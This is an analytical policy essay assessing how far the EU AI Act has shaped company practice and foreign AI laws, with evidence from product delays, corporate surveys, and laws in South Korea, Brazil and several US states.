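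Copyright policies and training-data summaries should show the EU's influence more clearly, because companies had been publishing less about their data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* explains that the summaries should let copyright holders check whether developers respected their wishes and help privacy authorities spot sensitive data. But Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that several major companies appear slow to comply and that their disclosures remain vague. The Commission could not fine companies during the first year, so they risked little by ignoring the rule. A rule that companies neglect in Europe is unlikely to change what they do elsewhere. California also has its own requirement to describe training data.

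### Products delayed or changed in Europe

Several companies have withheld AI products from the EU or offered a different version there, but the best-known cases have little to do with the AI Act.

Google launched its chatbot Bard in the US and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024 because the same regulator objected to training on Europeans' public posts. Meta released it there in March 2025 with fewer features than in the US. Both disputes concerned the GDPR. In July 2024 Meta also said it would withhold from the EU its next models that could handle images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Training data and privacy law appear to have been the main problem in that case too, though Meta's wording was broad enough to include the AI Act.

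In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their products to competitors. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Apple's behaviour fits well with Siegmann and Anderljung's guess that much of this law would have only a weak de facto effect, because separate versions would be cheap to make and the forbidden practices are profitable.

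These cases show that large companies can treat Europe differently, even with products as expensive to develop as language models. The companies usually delayed the product or removed features, neither of which requires much new development. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected smaller companies in particular to launch elsewhere first. All the companies here are very large, but newspapers would rarely report a small company skipping Europe.

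Labels on AI-generated content may provide the next test of the predictions. The transparency duties have applied since August 2026, and according to the law firm COBALT, the Commission has published guidelines and there is a voluntary code on marking. The Act's effect will still be hard to isolate, because some developers were already marking images and California had scheduled its own labelling law for the same day.

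### Surveys of companies

The largest survey is the AI Company Data Initiative, run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity. It collects public disclosures and survey answers from nearly 3,000 companies in eleven sectors, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. The finding that attracted the most attention, reported in Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, is that 47 percent of the companies that cite the Act have their headquarters outside the EU.

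Of the 2,973 companies, 13 percent had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those, or about 205 companies, mentioned the Act. About 96 of the 205 were based outside the EU, which is 3 percent of the whole sample. American companies made up 35 percent of the non-EU group, or roughly 34 companies, about half of them in information technology. The Foundation describes the effect as visible but not yet broad-based.

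Hajdari writes that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also that it covers any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU, so a company based in California or Tokyo may still have to comply. Many of the 96 probably sell in Europe and mention the Act because it applies to them, while others may mention it as a future risk. To find a de facto effect, researchers would have to compare what the same company offers customers inside and outside the EU, as Colvin's thesis partly did for the GDPR.

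The answers on particular practices are more informative. Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data, but they are a small, self-selected group, so this is weak evidence about foreign companies in general. Only 12.4 percent of all companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights. These results fit Engler's expectation that documentation would spread more easily than human oversight, but they would probably look similar without the Act, because writing a policy costs less than paying people to review decisions.

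Companies also have other reasons to publish AI policies. Thomson Reuters reports that the share of large listed US companies disclosing information about AI rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, while investors were paying more attention to how companies govern AI. An earlier analysis by the same initiative covered 1,000 companies and found that 38 percent of US firms had published AI policies. None of these figures measures compliance with the Act outside the EU.

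| Prediction | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies will stay in the EU market | The main US developers stayed, though some delayed products | Borne out so far |
| Companies will apply high-risk requirements abroad | The duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Untested |
| Some developers of general-purpose models will comply worldwide | Most large US developers signed the code, but other laws and earlier promises explain part of their behaviour | Partly borne out |
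| Smaller companies in particular will launch in Europe later | The best-known delays involve very large companies and other EU laws | Not borne out so far |
| Disclosure rules for chatbots and AI-generated content will have a weak effect abroad | The duties began in August 2026 | Untested |
| The Digital Markets Act will mostly have a weak de facto effect | Apple delayed AI features only in the EU | Borne out in this case |

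## Why other governments might copy the EU, and whether they have

Siegmann and Anderljung counted a foreign law that resembles the AI Act as a de jure Brussels Effect only if the EU had helped to cause it, because two governments facing the same problem may write similar rules independently. They suggested checking who legislated first and tracing a path by which the EU could have influenced the other government.

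Privacy law is a better test of whether governments have copied the EU. In 2012 the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf checked 33 privacy laws from outside Europe for ten features of the EU's 1995 data protection directive that earlier international agreements lacked. Nineteen of the laws had at least seven of the features, and thirteen had at least nine. Governments with the same problem may well reach the same broad answer independently, but they are much less likely to arrive at the same details.

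### Four channels

Siegmann and Anderljung described four channels by which EU rules could enter foreign law, and expected voluntary copying to matter most for AI. A government may copy an EU rule because it has seen the rule work or expects it to. Copying is more likely when the government already worries about the same problem, when the EU has legislated first, and when the EU promotes its solution abroad.

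Other governments copied the EU's 1985 product liability directive. Norway and Switzerland adopted its rules at the same time as the EU, and Australia, China, Japan, South Korea and others followed 7 to 15 years later. The obvious alternative was American liability law, but that led to more claims and larger awards, and foreign drafters may have found it harder to understand. If the 2024 AI Act spread at the same pace, the later copies would appear between 2031 and 2039, so finding few copies in 2026 would be weak evidence that other governments won't copy it.

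The EU can also spread its standards through international bodies, above all the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes voluntary technical standards. Some European standards for machinery safety became ISO standards. The EU has had an advantage in ISO because its standards bodies form a hierarchy, while the American system is decentralised. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a smaller advantage in AI, since China and the US now treat AI standards as a matter of national security. The EU could also be outvoted if its preferences are unusually strict.

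Lobbying is the third channel. A company that already follows EU rules everywhere has a reason to ask its own government to impose them on domestic rivals. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU precedent, the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, under which companies report on their environmental performance. European companies in the scheme joined environmental groups in promoting it, and in 1996 ISO adopted a similar standard, ISO 14001. Even this precedent is weak, because ISO 14001 is voluntary and no legislature had to pass it. California is a stronger example, because its car emission limits spread to other governments partly through companies that already met them.

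Finally, the EU can use trade or legal pressure. Under the GDPR, personal data flows more freely to countries whose privacy laws the EU considers adequate, and Japan strengthened its rules before it received that status. The draft AI Act included no such reward, so Siegmann and Anderljung called this channel implausible for AI. They may have dismissed it too quickly, because they note in their own appendix that the EU's 2019 trade deals with Mexico and with Mercosur, the South American bloc that includes Brazil, contained commitments on adopting CE marking, which high-risk AI systems must carry.

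### The forecasts

Siegmann and Anderljung expected most of the copying to happen in smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU, where incompatible rules would be costly and no large domestic AI companies would oppose the change. They thought China was more likely than the US to copy the EU, because it had borrowed from EU law on privacy, competition, chemicals and toy safety. But they did not expect China to restrict its government's use of AI, and China had already begun to write its own rules for recommendation algorithms.

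They thought US federal law was unlikely to follow the EU, though individual states might. If enough states did, companies might lobby for a similar federal law.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the requirements for high-risk systems were more likely to spread than the Act's whole structure. Every government has to decide what the developer of a risky system must do, even if it has a different list of risky uses or leaves enforcement to existing regulators. The EU's requirements could therefore become a "gold standard". If chatbot disclosure rules spread, Siegmann and Anderljung would credit California, which had legislated first.

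They also thought a Brussels Effect was more likely than a Washington or Beijing Effect. American federal rules were unlikely to be stricter than European ones, so companies that met EU rules would not have to do anything more to meet American ones. Companies often make separate products for China already, which keeps Chinese rules from affecting what they sell elsewhere. Chinese rules might still spread through Chinese exports, and governments with similar political aims might copy them.

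The forecast about trading partners has a mixed record. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, divides countries into those with general AI laws or bills (including South Korea, Vietnam, Peru, Brazil and Chile) and those that regulate AI sector by sector (including Britain, Japan, India, Singapore and Switzerland). Switzerland is the strongest evidence against the forecast, because the EU is its main trading partner and it copied the EU's product liability directive immediately. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but the law relies mostly on guidance and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table EU AI Act South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025), does not apply abroad.

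China still regulates particular applications of AI, including deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. Scholars there drafted a general AI law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted. China has therefore not yet copied the EU more clearly than the US has.

### Laws in South Korea, Brazil and the United States

| Law | Status | What resembles the EU's rules | Main difference |
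|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" AI, labels on AI-generated content, reach abroad | No list of banned uses; very low fines |
| Brazil's bill 2338 | Senate approved it; before the Chamber of Deputies in early 2026 | Bans and a high-risk category | More rights for individuals |
| Colorado's AI Act | Passed in 2024; start postponed to 30 June 2026 | Duties for developers and users of high-risk systems | Concerned mainly with discrimination |
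| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and incident reports for the largest models | Higher computing threshold; narrower set of risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's |

South Korea is the clearest case of copying. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, writes that the country modelled its AI law on the EU's but made it less strict. The science ministry wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI, and it had to satisfy activists and progressive lawmakers who wanted strong safeguards. This fits the voluntary channel. South Korea enacted the law on 21 January 2025, twelve days before the first EU bans applied, so its lawmakers acted before they could see how the EU's rules worked in practice.

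South Korea also drew on a Canadian bill, from which it took the term "high-impact AI". That bill died in January 2025 when the Canadian parliament's session ended. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* quotes a commentator, Hays, who sees no Brussels Effect because the Korean law addresses more immediate concerns and will be friendlier to industry. This is a good argument that the Korean and EU laws differ in strictness, but it does not refute Park's account of where the Korean law came from.

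How much of the EU's protection South Korea has adopted is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* gives the maximum fine as 30 million won, about $21,000, a tiny fraction of the EU's. The lawyer Lee (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a company must check whether its product counts as high-impact before offering it, and can ask the ministry if it is unsure. But the ministry's regulations narrowed the law. According to Park, they shifted protection from people affected by AI to its "users", who include companies. The protected party could then be a bank that buys credit-scoring software rather than the person who wants a loan. A presidential council has called for amendments, and Kim (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that lawyers were still complaining in November 2026 that nobody could tell which companies had which duties.

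Siegmann and Anderljung reported in 2022 that the rapporteur for an earlier AI bill in Brazil's lower house had called the EU's efforts the main inspiration for his changes. That bill left most regulation to existing authorities. The later Senate bill is closer to the EU's approach, with banned uses and a high-risk category, but it also gives individuals rights against AI systems in general. This is consistent with Brazil voluntarily copying the EU and adding provisions of its own. The bill had not become law when Park wrote, and in August 2026 Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, still described Brazil as "legislating".

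Colorado's law shares some of the EU's vocabulary, including "high-risk" systems and the "deployers" who use them, and it covers decisions about jobs, loans and education. These similarities are weak evidence of copying. Siegmann and Anderljung expected AI in hiring and lending to be controversial everywhere, and Colorado's main concern, discrimination, has a long history in American civil rights law. The law also lacks the EU's conformity assessments and CE marks. At most, it is a loose case of voluntary copying, though it does support the forecast that states would move before Congress.

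The case for EU influence is weaker still for California's SB 53, whose details point to an American origin on Greenleaf's kind of test. The law resembles the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in calling for safety frameworks and incident reports, but leading companies had published such frameworks before either existed, so the two could have a common source. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but the same figure used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison by Gomez and others that found no direct EU counterpart to SB 53's "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incidents".

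Lobbying gave the EU code a small part in California's debate. In August 2025 OpenAI asked the state's governor to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the code or made a safety agreement with the federal government. This is close to the third channel, but Siegmann and Anderljung had imagined companies asking governments to bind their rivals, whereas OpenAI wanted to avoid a second set of rules. New York then followed California closely, which is better evidence of a California Effect than of a Brussels Effect. New York does, however, give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

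Schwab and colleagues' wider survey suggests that ideas about how to regulate AI have spread further than legal duties. They studied rules relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the US or China. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to test their models. So far, other governments have not widely copied the EU's rules for these models into law, but the rules were little more than a year old, so that may change.

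### Opposition from Washington

The Trump administration has opposed both European and state AI rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's approach as excessive. The administration then backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 he asked Congress for national legislation. His proposal included child safety, copyright and innovation, and did not resemble the EU's system of risk levels.

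All this supports the forecast that federal law would not follow the EU. It fits less well with the idea that state laws would lead companies to seek a similar federal law. Companies facing many different state rules want a single national rule, but they can ask Congress to override the states with a weaker one, and several large AI developers have favoured federal rules that would do so.

American pressure may also discourage other countries from copying the EU. Schwab and colleagues summarise the view of Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, that EU technology rules once spread because few people outside the field paid attention to them. If he is right, Siegmann and Anderljung's precedents make copying look more likely than it is, because product liability and machinery standards never became a major dispute between the US and its allies.

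### Whether European values spread with the rules

A government could copy the Act and still fail to protect the people the EU had in mind. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) trace this problem to the EU's limited powers. The EU can pass laws to create a single market, but not solely to protect fundamental rights. The Commission therefore built the Act largely on product safety law, which treats risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity.

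That works reasonably well for a machine that might injure its operator, but less well for harm that builds up from many small intrusions, or for rights that nobody can sensibly express as a number. Companies must also turn abstract requirements into software, often using standards that private bodies write with little public involvement. Almada and Radu fear that governments will copy these weaknesses and that people will assume a compliant system respects their rights.

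They consider this less likely to happen through legislation than through companies, because most other countries can write a rights-based law if they want one. Brazil's bill counts against their worry, since it adds individual rights to a risk-based structure. South Korea's regulations fit the worry better, though the ministry had domestic reasons for weakening the protection of affected people. A product safety law is better than no AI law, but worse than a stronger law the country would otherwise have passed.

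Almada and Radu also criticise the EU's part in negotiating an AI convention at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. The convention could have made up for gaps in the Act by setting principles for all AI systems. In November 2022, however, EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for them. Under draft instructions, it was to seek a text fully compatible with the Act. Almada and Radu thought this use of the multilateral channel would weaken the convention. The convention may still spread European ideas to countries that reject the Act's approach. Switzerland, for example, planned to draft a bill implementing the convention by the end of 2026.

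*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a further concern that EU rules may not suit the norms, economies or enforcement agencies of poorer countries. A regulator with few technical staff could struggle to check a conformity assessment, even if the EU had designed it well. This concern matters for Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast because they expected such countries to be among the most likely to copy the EU.

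### Export or exchange

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that "export" is the right description. He prefers experimentalist governance, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, governments that face the same uncertain problem try different solutions, watch one another and borrow what seems to work. The EU is one of several participants and also learns from the others.

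Crum points out that the Act leaves much to later standards and codes, and divides enforcement between national authorities and the Commission. He thinks other governments will find such an unfinished system hard to copy in full, though they may borrow parts, such as the bans.

There is good evidence that the EU has both influenced AI rules elsewhere and borrowed from them. The EU's expert group on AI influenced the principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The EU later changed its legal definition of AI to match international ones, notably the OECD's. South Korea drew on both European and Canadian proposals, and may now become a model itself. Shim (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud business has praised South Korea's decision to put guidance before penalties in the first year.

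Siegmann and Anderljung could accept most of this. They predicted partial copying, and their voluntary channel already includes governments that learn from the EU's results. Crum calls them "particularly confident" about the Act's influence, but they often said they were unsure. His theory is also hard to test, because it can explain both why rules converge (governments learn the same lesson) and why they remain different (governments face different circumstances). But it describes South Korea and Brazil better than the view that the EU writes the rules and others adopt them.

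In her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, Bradford was more optimistic than Crum, writing that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". According to Crum, Bradford expected China's approach to spread outside the democratic world, but thought democracies would come to prefer the EU's emphasis on rights to the American reliance on markets. She wrote before the EU settled the final Act, and Crum notes that the book does not mention ChatGPT. Since then, Britain and Japan have kept lighter rules, and the EU has postponed much of the Act.
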